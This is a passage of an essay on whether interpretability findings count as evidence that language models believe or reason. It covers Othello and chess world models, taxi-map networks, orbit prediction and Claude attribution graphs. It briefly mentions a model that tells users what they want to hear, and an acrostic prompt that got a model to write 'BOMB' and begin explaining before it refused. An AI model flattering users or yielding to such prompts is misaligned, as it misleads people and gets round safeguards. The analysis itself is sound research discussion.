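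Critics of Cammarata's essay made related points. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing an article in MIT Technology Review, reported that Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and said it makes the underlying problems no easier. Potts has defended the field in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, which responds to people who think that meaningful interpretability is impossible. *Media Monitor* also reported that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 percent of a top model's workings, and that he thought the essay would mislead the public about the state of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, a coauthor of the work on illusory swaps, found the essay interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. He also thinks it uses the word "readable" too loosely,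 as IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reported.

Cammarata's 90 percent and Hilton's 0.01 percent measure different things. Cammarata counts the neurons whose function someone can describe, while Hilton estimates how much of the model's working anyone can explain, including how hundreds of thousands of neurons combine to write a proof or a poem. Cammarata says it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. For claims about thought, the combinations probably matter more than individual neurons, since a single neuron is unlikely to account for a belief or a chain of reasoning. Because so much of a large model is still unexplained, failing to find a mechanism is weak evidence that it isn't there.

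## When does an internal finding count for or against an attribution of thought?

Suppose researchers overcame these difficulties for one narrow task and established that a language model keeps separate records of where Maxi thinks his chocolate is and where it really is, and that it uses the first record when it answers "blue". Many people would say this supports the claim that the model understands that Maxi has a false belief, but they could have quite different reasons.

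They might think that representing Maxi's belief, and using that representation, is part of what understanding him is. On this constitutive view, the finding is direct evidence, because it shows that the model meets one condition for understanding. Or they might think that understanding is a matter of how the model would behave across a wide range of situations. In that case the finding is indirect evidence, because it helps to predict behavior that nobody has tested yet. A model that works this way will probably also answer correctly when the cupboard doors are transparent, or when Maxi's sister tells him about the move.

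The difference matters if a model would pass every possible test about false beliefs but contains no record of what Maxi thinks. (Block's lookup machine is an extreme example.) On a constitutive view, this model does not understand Maxi. If understanding is a matter of behavior, the model does understand him, and the missing record was only a reason to expect mistakes, which the model does not make.

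For some mental capacities, we already treat the internal process as part of what it is to have the capacity. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (Shevlin, 2026) gives the example of people with aphantasia, who report little or no mental imagery but still do well at tasks for which most people use it, such as rotating an object in the mind. We say that they manage without imagery, not that they have an unusual kind of it, and brain studies support this by showing that they rely less on visual networks. Shevlin calls a concept "deep" if it depends on how a result comes about, and "shallow" if it mostly doesn't. "Swim" is fairly deep, since we don't say that submarines swim. "Fly" is shallower, since it applies to birds, helicopters and rockets.

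If Shevlin is right, the answer may depend on the kind of thinking. He considers belief and desire relatively shallow, because we usually attribute them based on stable patterns in what people do. Reasoning seems deeper, since the word refers to a process. Millière and Buckner describe the philosopher Nicholas Shea's distinction between steps that depend on particular contents and steps that don't. A model that completes "Curiosity killed the" with "cat" may be using a learned link between those particular words. But the rule for inferring "Q" from "if P then Q" and "P" works the same way whatever P and Q are. If reasoning requires rules that work regardless of subject matter, two systems could print the same conclusion even though only one reached it by reasoning.

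### What each theory of thinking allows

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) describes logical behaviorism as the view that a statement about someone's mind means the same as a statement about how they are disposed to behave. For example, "Amelia is thirsty" means roughly that she will drink if someone offers her water. If this view is right, nothing inside a model can be part of its thinking, and an internal finding matters only as evidence of what the model would do. Critics objected that no mental state leads to any particular behavior by itself. Gene may believe that it is about to rain and still leave his umbrella at home because he enjoys singing in the rain.

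Schwitzgebel (2022), in *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective*, defends dispositionalism, on which you believe there is beer in the fridge if you are disposed to go there when you want one, to say "yes" if someone asks, to feel surprised if you find none, and so on. On his view, the mechanism behind these dispositions doesn't matter. But the dispositions include inferences as well as outward behavior, such as concluding that there is beer in the house. An experiment that traced a model's activations from "beer in the fridge" to "beer in the house" could therefore be direct evidence of one of the dispositions that make up the belief, though it would not be enough by itself to show that the model has the belief. Schwitzgebel compares belief to a personality trait, which people can have to varying degrees. Even if extraverts turn out to have an internal switch set to "E", the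 switch isn't what makes them extraverts.

Interpretationists, such as Daniel Dennett, hold that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them is the best way to explain its behavior. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), point out that on this view internal states are not directly relevant but could still matter indirectly. They think the most serious threat to attributing beliefs to language models is instability, since a small change to a prompt can change what a model says. The model may have no settled beliefs, or it may have a steady goal, such as pleasing the user, and say different things to different users to achieve it. If researchers found a representation of such a goal, an interpretationist would expect the model to keep telling people what they want to hear in untested conversations.

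*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) also starts from behavior, but takes no position on what would ultimately justify words such as "belief". It examines whether descriptions of a model's beliefs describe its behavior well. It argues that this work complements interpretability, because researchers need a precise account of the behavior before they can look for the mechanism behind it.

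Functionalists think that a mental state is defined by its role, that is, by what causes it and how it combines with other states to cause behavior. Since these roles connect internal states to one another, internal evidence bears directly on whether a system thinks. How much detail matters depends on where the description of the roles comes from.

Some functionalists take their description of mental states from everyday psychology, which consists of platitudes. For example, someone who wants coffee, and has no stronger desire to avoid it, will tend to order it. Very different mechanisms could satisfy such platitudes, so the details of a circuit would rarely matter. But an internal finding might show that a system has no states that play the roles the platitudes describe, as is arguably true of the lookup machine. Block objected that a description this loose might even fit something without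 a mind, such as the economy of Bolivia.

Other functionalists take the description from scientific psychology, so the details matter. Shevlin cites the philosophers Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum, who argue that beliefs are essentially states that we acquire automatically, that tend to grow stronger with time or repetition, and that make us uncomfortable when we meet contrary evidence. Shevlin thinks language models probably don't meet these criteria. On this account, internal evidence could rule out belief in a model that behaves just as a believer would. The usual objection is that the account is chauvinistic, because its criteria describe quirks of human psychology that Block's Martians might lack too. Shevlin suggests looking for a broader category that covers both people and models. Biologists do something similar when they say that both vertebrates and insects see, although light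 has opposite electrical effects on their receptor cells.

Representationalists rely on internal findings most heavily. They hold that to believe something is to have a representation with that content stored in the mind and available for reasoning. This can lead them to attribute a belief even when much of a person's behavior suggests otherwise. Mandelbaum thinks that if someone tells you dogs are made of paper, you will store the claim and so believe it, even though you reject it as absurd. Schwitzgebel finds this unintuitive. He allows that people may store contradictory representations, but denies that storing a representation is the same as believing its content.

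Goldstein and Levinstein think the question of whether models have beliefs is easier for representationalists than for interpretationists, because researchers have complete access to a model's internal states and still have much to learn from them. But they add that even for representationalists, a stored content usually has to guide what the system does to count as a belief. Unstable behavior is therefore a problem for attributing beliefs on this theory too.

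John Searle argued that running a program is never enough for understanding. A person who knows no Chinese could follow a program's instructions and produce perfect Chinese answers without understanding them. If Searle is right, no finding about a model's computations can show that it understands anything. He thought understanding requires the causal powers of a brain, which interpretability doesn't study. Searle granted that it would be reasonable to attribute a mind to a robot that behaved exactly like a person, but only until we learned that a program produced the behavior. We know from the start that programs produce language models' behavior, so on his view the details of their circuits make no difference either way.

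### Rebutting and undercutting an attribution

Evidence can count against an attribution of thought without showing that it is false. In *Defeasible Reasoning*, John Pollock uses swans to distinguish rebutting defeaters from undercutting ones. If you have seen many swans, all of them white, you have a reason to think that all swans are white. A black swan is a rebutting defeater, meaning a reason to think that the conclusion is false. So is the word of Herbert, an ornithologist, who tells you that some swans are not white. If Simon, whom you trust, then tells you that Herbert is incompetent, you have an undercutting defeater. It removes the support Herbert's word gave to the claim that some swans are not white, but it is no reason to think that the claim is false, since an incompetent ornithologist may still be right.

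Othello-GPT, the model trained on lists of Othello moves, provides a rebutting example. It usually produces legal moves, and Millière and Buckner report later research suggesting that it does so by combining many local rules, some of which conflict with one another. This is a reason to think it is false that the model understands the game by working from a single, consistent picture of the board, as its legal moves might suggest. It is less clear that the model fails to understand Othello, because one could hold that a good enough collection of rules is a way of understanding a game.

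When a model writes out a sensible chain of reasoning before it answers, the chain is weaker evidence than it seems that the model reasoned its way to the answer. Millière and Buckner cite experiments in which the validity of the chain had surprisingly little to do with whether the answer was correct. Some models even performed better after training on invalid or nonsensical chains. These results undercut the inference from a sensible chain to sensible reasoning, but they don't show that the model failed to reason, since it might have done so in its activations without writing down the real steps. An internal finding could undercut the same inference, for instance by showing that the model's answer was already determined before it wrote the first step.

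Internal findings can undercut an attribution of thought even for people who reject constitutive views. Suppose a dispositionalist sees a model answer a hundred questions correctly and infers that it would answer similar questions correctly too. If researchers then discover that the model had stored those hundred answers, the inference loses its support. Whether a finding can rebut an attribution depends more on which theory one holds. A representationalist who learns that a model lacks the right representation can conclude that it lacks the belief, while a dispositionalist can conclude only that the model will probably make a mistake somewhere, and must give up that prediction if it never makes one.

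A defeater can itself be defeated. In Pollock's example, Simon's remark about Herbert restores the original reason for thinking that all swans are white. Suppose a probe seems to show that a model has merely stored its answers, but it gives the same result for a network with random weights. The probe's result then no longer counts against the model, and the behavioral evidence is as good as it was before.

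Sometimes two equally good arguments have contradictory conclusions. If Jones tells you that it is raining and Smith, who is just as reliable, tells you that it isn't, Pollock thinks you should form no belief about whether it is raining. Méloux and colleagues found perfect implementations of two different algorithms in a small XOR network. It seems right to form no belief about which algorithm the network uses, at least if only one of them can be its real method.

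Philosophers disagree about exactly how undercutting works. Scott Sturgeon argued that an undercutting defeater has force only when combined with a belief about the basis of one's original belief. Casullo (2016) rejects this in *Pollock and Sturgeon on defeaters*. Whoever is right, it helps to keep track of what an attribution rests on. If a programmer thinks a model can reason because it found a bug in her unpublished code, learning that a reasoning benchmark leaked into the model's training data shouldn't weaken her belief.

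### How much can an internal finding add?

Probabilities make it possible to compare the two kinds of evidence. Let R be the claim that a system reasons, B its behavior and F an internal finding. Bayes' theorem gives

odds of R after B and F = odds of R before × P(B | R) / P(B | not R) × P(F | R, B) / P(F | not R, B).

The last two probabilities take the behavior as given, because by the time researchers look inside the model they already know how it behaved.

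Start at even odds, 1 to 1. The system solves a set of puzzles, which has a probability of 0.9 if it reasons and 0.6 if it gets by on memory and shortcuts. The ratio is 1.5, so the probability that it reasons rises from 50 to 60 percent. Researchers then look for a mechanism that carries out the steps of a solution. Suppose that they have a 0.7 chance of finding one if the system reasons and a 0.1 chance if it doesn't, and that these chances don't depend on whether it solved the puzzles. If they find the mechanism, the odds become

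1 × (0.9 / 0.6) × (0.7 / 0.1) = 1 × 1.5 × 7 = 10.5,

or 10.5 to 1, which is a probability of about 91 percent. If they don't find it, the last ratio is 0.3 / 0.9 instead of 0.7 / 0.1. The odds are then 0.5 to 1, and the probability falls to about 33 percent.

Now suppose that the internal measure is a probe on the model's last layer, which researchers have trained to predict whether the model is about to give the right answer. If the model solves the puzzles, the probe will nearly always predict success, whether or not the model reasons. Given the behavior, say that this result has a probability of 0.95 if the model reasons and 0.9 if it doesn't. The odds are then

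1 × (0.9 / 0.6) × (0.95 / 0.9) ≈ 1.58,

which is a probability of about 61 percent. The probe has added roughly one percentage point to what the behavior had already shown. It measures something inside the model, but it does little more than restate the model's answers.

The two measures differ in how predictable their results were. Once the puzzles had raised the probability of reasoning to 60 percent, the chance of finding the mechanism was

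0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.46,

so the search could easily have gone either way. By the same calculation, the chance that the probe would predict success was 0.93. Internal evidence adds most when it could have come out otherwise given the same behavior. It must also be more likely to come out one way if the system reasons than if it doesn't. The last digit of some weight in the network could easily have been different, but it is no evidence of anything.

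Goldstein and Levinstein describe a real case in which the same behavior had different causes. Researchers trained a network to do modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, so that 9 plus 5 is 2. Early in training, the network had memorized its examples, so it got all of them right but did badly on new sums. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, it could do new sums as well, and the researchers found that it had learned a general method, which in effect places the numbers on a circle and adds them there. Testing the network only on its training examples would have given a perfect score at both stages, but examining its mechanism would have revealed the difference.

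A behaviorist could fairly reply that behavior on new sums also distinguished them, so the internal evidence was useful here but not essential. Internal evidence is needed more when nobody can be sure which questions are new, as is often true of a model trained on trillions of words.

The hardest number to estimate is the 0.1, the chance of a false positive. Untrained networks give only a rough idea of it because they can't solve the puzzles. A better comparison would be a trained network that solves them and is known to use memory or shortcuts. The modular addition experiment provided one early in training, when the network answered its training examples correctly from memory. Researchers seldom have such a comparison for a large language model.

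*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* is surely right that researchers need to know which behavior they are trying to explain when they search for a mechanism. But they risk adjusting their description of the mechanism until it matches that behavior, then counting the match as further evidence. Distributed Alignment Search carries this risk, which is another reason to test its mappings on inputs that weren't used to find them.

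The probabilities also depend on a theory of thinking. For Searle, the ratio for any finding about a model's computations is 1. A dispositionalist should accept a ratio of 7 only if systems with the mechanism are much more likely to keep solving new kinds of puzzles, which researchers can test. Someone who thinks that reasoning requires the mechanism will put P(F | R) below 1 only because the search might miss it. For them, a thorough search that found nothing would be nearly conclusive evidence that the model doesn't reason. Two people could therefore agree on every measurement and still reasonably disagree about how likely it is that the model reasons.

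## Do language models build internal models of what they describe?

Someone who hears the moves of a chess game read aloud can keep track of the position without seeing the board. They have a world model of the game, which is an internal representation with the same structure as the situation it represents. They use it to work out things such as what could happen next. Many people think that understanding a description involves building such a model. Researchers have looked for world models mainly in board games, street maps and planetary orbits, because they know what a correct model of these would contain.

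### Learning Othello from lists of moves

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change color. The researchers trained the network to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves, with each game given only as a list of squares, such as "F5 D6 C3". They gave it no information about the rules, or even that C4 is next to B4.

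After training, the network's top choice of move was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent for an untrained network. Othello has far too many possible games for a network to memorize, and a second test also counted against memorization. Another network was trained without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. Its top choice was still illegal only 0.02 percent of the time.

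To test whether the network kept track of the board, the researchers trained probes to predict from its activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes had error rates above 20 percent at every layer. A probe with an extra layer, which can compute more than a weighted sum, reduced the error rate to 1.7 percent. The same kind of probe was wrong about 26 percent of the time on an untrained network, so the extra layer alone doesn't explain the low error rate.

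The researchers then edited the network's internal representation of the board. To change a white disc at E6 to black, for example, they adjusted the activations until the probe classified the disc as black, left the list of moves unchanged, and let the network finish its computation. Changing a disc changes which moves are legal, so they compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each illegal move included and each legal move omitted as an error. Across 1,000 edits, the network averaged 0.12 errors per position. The average would have been 2.68 if the edits had no effect.

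Another 1,000 edits produced boards that no legal game can reach, and the average for these was 0.06 errors, against 2.59. This result is the most impressive because the network could not have stored the right moves for positions that never occur. It is strong evidence that the network works out legal moves at least partly from a representation of the board.

### "Mine or yours"

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network stored the board in a simple form, with each disc represented as belonging to the player whose turn it was ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). Linear probes trained on these labels were 99.6 percent accurate, compared with about 75 percent for probes trained on black and white. The failure of the black-and-white probes had suggested that the network stored the board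 in some complicated form.

A little algebra shows why the label makes such a difference. Let m be 1 if a disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let t be 1 if it is Black's turn and −1 if it is White's. The color of the disc, with 1 for black and −1 for white, is then

c = m × t.

The color c is the product of m and t, which no weighted sum of m and t can give. If a network stores m and t but not c, a linear probe for color will therefore fail, even though m and t together determine the color. The more flexible probe succeeded because it could multiply m and t.

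In hindsight the network's scheme is more sensible, since Othello's rules are the same for both players. It also made the edits simpler. To turn one of the opponent's discs into the current player's, Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" direction for that square to the activations. This gave 0.10 errors per position, about the same as the earlier, more elaborate method.

Nanda and colleagues conclude that researchers risk "projecting our preconceptions" when they choose what to probe for. If Li and colleagues had tried only linear probes, they might have inferred that the network had no good representation of the board. A failed probe shows only that it could not find a particular variable in a particular form. The new label also made the positive evidence stronger, since a linear probe is much less able than a flexible one to compute the board itself when the network doesn't represent it.

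These results came from a network trained on random games. Nanda and colleagues' methods had worked poorly on a network trained on human games, which raised the possibility that networks form good world models only from artificial data. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that the earlier network had been trained on too few human games. He trained networks on 16 million human chess games, about 120 times as many, to predict the written record one character at a time. The larger network's moves were legal 99.8 percent of the time. Linear probes identified the contents of a square with 99.6 percent accuracy, compared with about 75 percent for an untrained network.

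Karvonen also deleted pieces from the network's internal board. He chose a piece the network was about to move and subtracted the direction representing that piece on that square. This raised the share of the network's moves that were legal on a board without the piece from about 41 percent to 92 percent. Without the edit, moves were illegal mostly because the network still moved the missing piece. The edit also made the positions of other pawns less distinct.

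The chess network also represented the players' skill. A probe could tell whether White was strong or weak with about 90 percent accuracy, against 69 percent for an untrained network. In games against a chess program that began with 20 random moves, adding a "high skill" direction raised the network's win rate from 17 to 43 percent. Karvonen suggests that the random moves had led the network to represent the players as weak and predict weak moves. If so, it could play better than it did without the added direction. The imitation hypothesis implies the same about language models generally, because a system that predicts what a particular sort of person would write may not show everything it can do.

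### How much does a world model have to include?

Goldstein and Levinstein collect five conditions from philosophical theories of representation and use Othello-GPT as one of their main examples. An internal state should

- carry information about the world;
- help to cause the system's behavior;
- take part in patterns of reasoning that everyday psychology would recognize;
- mirror the structure of what it represents; and
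- have emerged from some process of selection, such as evolution or training.

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet all five conditions. For Othello-GPT, the probes provide evidence about the first condition and the edits about the second. The evidence on structure is more mixed. Li and colleagues found that the directions their probes learned for neighboring squares formed a pattern somewhat like the board's grid, but probes on an untrained network produced a jumbled version of the same grid.

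A network could meet these conditions without learning the rules of the game as a person would state them. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes the local rules that may produce Othello-GPT's moves as "bags of heuristics". One such heuristic might be that if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are both occupied, then B4 now belongs to the player who moved. This is often right, but it can fail if that player has no disc at the other end to close the line. A network with enough overlapping rules like this could get nearly every position right without applying the general rule of capture.

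Nanda and colleagues also found signs of more than one mechanism. From about the thirtieth move on, Othello-GPT often had the right legal moves at an earlier layer than it had the whole board right. Most empty squares are legal moves late in the game, so a simpler method may be enough. But editing the network's internal board in these late positions changed the predicted moves almost as it should, with 0.11 errors per position compared with 1.99 without the edit. The network seems to use both its internal board and shortcuts that bypass it.

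*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) separates three kinds of understanding: having a concept of a thing, keeping track of the state of the world, and grasping a principle that unifies many facts. The edits are good evidence that Othello-GPT keeps track of the state of the board. If the network does rely on a bag of heuristics, that is evidence that it has not grasped the principle of capture. The claim that it "understands Othello" combines these two kinds of understanding, so people can cite the same network for and against it.

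### A street map of Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, proposed a criterion that doesn't require looking inside a network. It applies to any world with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. Let C_world(q) be all the sequences of moves that are possible from state q, and let C_model(s) be all the sequences that the model would accept after a history s. The model has recovered the world if

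C_model(s) = C_world(q)

for every state q and every history s that leads to it.

A language model may make legal moves nearly all the time and still be far from having an accurate internal model of the game. In a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, where players drop discs until the board is full, a program that picks columns at random, with no record of the board, will make a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions, because columns are rarely full. Vafa and colleagues therefore test longer sequences. Two histories that lead to the same state should allow the same continuations, which they call compression, and histories that lead to different states should allow different ones.

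They applied these tests to networks trained on taxi rides in Manhattan. Each ride gave a starting point, a destination and a list of turns, such as "N NW NE E". The true map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. One network learned from the shortest routes between pairs of points, one from slightly varied shortest routes, and one from random walks. Between 96 and 99 percent of the networks' routes were valid, and 97 percent of the first network's routes were the shortest possible.

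The networks did much worse on compression, scoring 0.10, 0.05 and 0.50 out of a possible 1. Vafa and colleagues then tried to draw the map implied by the random-walk network's routes. The map had streets labeled northwest that ran east, and others that could exist only as flyovers. Random errors could not explain this, because routes from the true map with the same rate of errors produced a much more accurate map. The researchers also forced the networks to take detours. When they replaced 10 percent of the shortest-route network's turns with random legal ones, only 8 percent of its routes were valid. The random-walk network did much better, but its figure fell to 51 percent when they replaced three quarters of its turns with its least favored legal turn.

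Vafa and colleagues concluded that the networks were very far from recovering the true map. Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the random-walk network and found an accurate map. They computed a direction for each intersection by averaging the network's activations when the taxi was there and subtracting the overall average. For 99.6 percent of intersections, these directions identified the taxi's location correctly at least 90 percent of the time.

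To test whether the network used these directions, the researchers picked two intersections that were each one move from the destination but required different turns to reach it. With the taxi at the first intersection, they subtracted that intersection's direction from the activations and added the second's. In 93 percent of 200 cases, the network chose the turn that was right for the second intersection. It never chose that turn without the edit, and chose it 8 percent of the time when they used the directions of random intersections. The network also encoded which way the destination lay. When the researchers removed this information, the taxi still made legal turns but had great difficulty reaching distant destinations.

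The network's map was good but its routes were bad, and Beckmann and colleagues traced the problem to how the network represents the taxi's position. It packs thousands of intersections into a small part of its activation space, so their directions overlap. Late in a long ride, if the destination is still far away, the signal for the taxi's current position weakens and noise can make another intersection more active. The network may then produce a turn that would be legal at that other intersection. Rides like this were common in the tests but almost absent from training. In all 94 pairs of routes the researchers examined that had failed the compression test, the network had correctly represented both routes as ending at the same place, and the errors came later in the ride.

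When the researchers strengthened the signal for the correct position throughout a ride, the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69. In their version of the map-drawing test, the share of rides without illegal moves rose from 91.5 to 97.3 percent. Success on detours rose only from 63 to 72 percent, so the stronger signal did not eliminate the model's errors.

The table below compares the three networks, with compression scores from Vafa and colleagues and the last two columns from Beckmann and colleagues. "Streets recovered" is how often a probe could predict which intersection a given turn leads to.

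| Training routes | Legal next turns | Compression score | Intersections identified reliably | Streets recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | nearly 100% | 0.10 | 12.7% | 23.5% |
| Varied shortest | nearly 100% | 0.05 | 17.1% | 12.2% |
| Random walks | nearly 100% | 0.50 | 99.6% | 89.2% |

Behavior and internal evidence disagree here in both directions. The random-walk network produced routes that implied an impossible city, but it had a good map. The shortest-route network nearly always found the best route, which is just what we would expect from someone who knows the city, and its map was poor. (How poor depends partly on the measure. Vafa and colleagues' own probe identified the taxi's current intersection 91 percent of the time in that network, perhaps because it counted every moment of every ride equally, while Beckmann and colleagues counted intersections.)

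The later study gives another explanation for the random-walk network's bad routes, so those routes no longer support the claim that the network has no map. A defender of the original verdict can reply that a map is of limited use to a driver who keeps losing track of where she is, and that Vafa and colleagues defined recovery by what a model produces. The network still fails by that definition. Beckmann and colleagues suggest that researchers stop asking whether a network has a world model and instead examine the separate abilities involved in using one, such as representing the streets, locating oneself and heading for a destination. This approach describes their findings better, but it gives no simple answer to whether the network understands the city.

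### Kepler or Newton?

Johannes Kepler described the orbits of the planets as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them by a force,

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. In their 2025 paper, Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network that predicts orbits well has learned anything like Newton's law. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999. (R² measures how much of the variation a prediction accounts for, and its maximum is 1.)

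They then trained the network a little further to predict forces, on the theory that a network that had already learned Newtonian mechanics should pick this up from a few examples. Its predictions were poor. They also used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its predictions, and got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. For one sample it was

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)),

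which doesn't even depend on distance. When they gave a simple method the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law all five times.

This test is behavioral because it examines how the network applies what it has learned to a new task. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked inside the same network to find out why it failed. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token, so the network started training with no information about which bins were close together. Even after training, a linear probe could recover the coordinates only roughly, with an R² of about 0.86. A network that represents positions this poorly can hardly compute the distance that Newton's law requires.

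Liu and colleagues trained new networks on continuous coordinates and varied how many past positions each could use. With 100 positions, probes could read the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.998, but the force less well, at about 0.9. With only two, the probes read the force better than the ellipse's dimensions, with an R² of about 0.999 for force. Liu and colleagues call the first network's world model Keplerian and the second's Newtonian. The Keplerian network also made more accurate predictions.

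The Newtonian result is less striking than it looks. If a planet is at r₁, then r₂, then r₃ at equal short intervals, its acceleration is approximately proportional to

r₃ − 2r₂ + r₁.

The network receives r₁ and r₂ and must predict r₃. Any network that does this well and keeps its inputs will contain all three, and a linear probe can then read the force components from them, even if the network didn't calculate a force to make its prediction. Liu and colleagues relied on probes and did not edit the represented force to see whether the predicted orbit changed. Until someone runs that test, the claim that the network uses Newton's law is weaker than the claim that Othello-GPT uses a board.

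Their Keplerian network still shows that failing to find Newton's law doesn't mean a network has learned nothing about orbits. An ellipse is a real feature of an orbit, just as "mine" and "yours" are real features of an Othello position. Liu and colleagues say such a network is effectively memorizing its training data, but this seems too harsh, since fitting an ellipse to a new planet takes more than memory. Their argument that a network with the underlying law should do better in situations unlike any in its training data is more persuasive, though they present it as speculation.

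### What about large general models?

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the Othello experiment with seven language models, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report recovering the board layout with up to 99 percent accuracy using an unsupervised method, and found that the models had learned very similar features of the board. The original result is therefore less likely to be a quirk of one network. But they trained these models on Othello moves, as in the original experiment, so the result does not show that a general model keeps track of the board when a user describes a game.

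Behavioral tests of general models have given mixed results. In the 2024 study, Vafa and colleagues gave models puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the arrangement, but it scored only 0.21 on compression, meaning that it often gave different answers about what could follow from two equivalent sets of clues. In 2025, they gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the positions of a planet orbiting the sun, along with ten values of the force on it, and asked for the rest. Most of the predictions were poor. One would expect the models to have learned Newton's law from their training text, but the prompt never said that the numbers were forces, so they may not have recognized that the law applied, as might also happen to a person who has passed a physics exam.

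Internal evidence about large models is mostly piecemeal. Beckmann and Queloz describe a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, found by Anthropic's researchers, that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and in pictures. When the researchers held the feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model generated text identifying itself as the bridge. This supports the claim that the model has something like a concept of the bridge, which is the first of Beckmann and Queloz's three kinds of understanding. It is weaker evidence than the Othello edits because forcing a feature so far outside its usual range shows that it can affect the output, but not how the model uses it in ordinary conversation. One feature is also little evidence of whether the model represents how the bridge relates to the rest of San Francisco, as a world model of the city would.

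Other studies have tested whether models represent a whole situation. Beckmann and colleagues cite work from 2025 and 2026 that found representations of spatial layouts in language models. They also cite a 2026 study by Michael Lepori and colleagues, in which models formed representations from information in the prompt but sometimes failed to use them in tasks that required them.

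## Do models reason by the steps they appear to take?

A model can represent a situation accurately and still answer questions about it from memory. If it reasons, its answer should depend on intermediate conclusions it worked out. Models often write such conclusions down, or describe them when asked, but they may not have reached their answers that way.

### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for intermediate steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They used attribution graphs, which trace how features activate one another on a single prompt. The model completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A person might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. The model could have done the same, or it could have learned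 from its training text that "Austin" tends to follow such a sentence.

The graph contained both a two-step path and a shortcut. In the two-step path, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for saying a capital to promote "Austin". Since the graph describes a replacement model, the researchers tested it by suppressing groups of features in Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, it completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

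The researchers also replaced the intermediate step. They found the model's California features by running it on the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas. Then they ran the Dallas sentence again, suppressing the Texas features and activating the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still mentioned Dallas. This answer can be explained if the model first identifies a state and then looks up its capital, but not if it relies only on a stored link between Dallas and Austin.

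The model combined two facts to answer a question that neither answers alone, and the second step also worked with a state unrelated to the prompt. This is a modest sort of reasoning, even if a skeptic could describe it as merely retrieving two facts in a row. Each step does seem to rely on a learned link between particular contents, which on Shea's distinction is the less demanding kind of inference. Block's lookup machine does nothing like it. Lindsey and colleagues present their examples as existence proofs, which show that the model sometimes reasons in this way but not how often.

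### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. They had expected the model, which produces one token at a time, to improvise the line and look for a rhyme only when it reached the end.

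The researchers then suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features at the line break and activated one for "green", which made the model much more likely to end the line with "green". The same change at any other token had no effect. When they injected "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the injected word 70 percent of the time. A poem about moonlight, for instance, continued "Upon the meadow's verdant green."

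The feature for "rabbit" also affected the words in between. It helped produce "like", and when the researchers suppressed the feature, the model instead produced a different word that could lead to "habit". This is the best evidence that the feature works as a plan, because a mere forecast of the last word would not influence the words before it. However, the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, so either the model doesn't always plan or their method missed some of its plans.

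In another case the model had less foresight than its output suggested. A prompt asked it to put together the first letters of "Babies Outlive Mustard Block" and explain how to make the result. The model wrote "BOMB" and began to explain before refusing. According to the attribution graph, separate paths contributed the separate letters, and the model never combined them into a representation of the word. Even after writing "BOMB", it did not connect the word with the request to make one. When the researchers activated a feature for making a bomb at that point, the model could refuse at once. This is evidence against the claim that the model knowingly complied at the start, though it quite possibly understood the request a few words later.

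### How Claude adds 36 and 59

When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, it uses two paths at the same time. One estimates the sum as near 92, using features for a number near 36 and a number near 60. The other finds the last digit, using a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9, which leads to a feature for sums that end in 5. Together, the two paths give 95, the only number within five of 92 that ends in 5.

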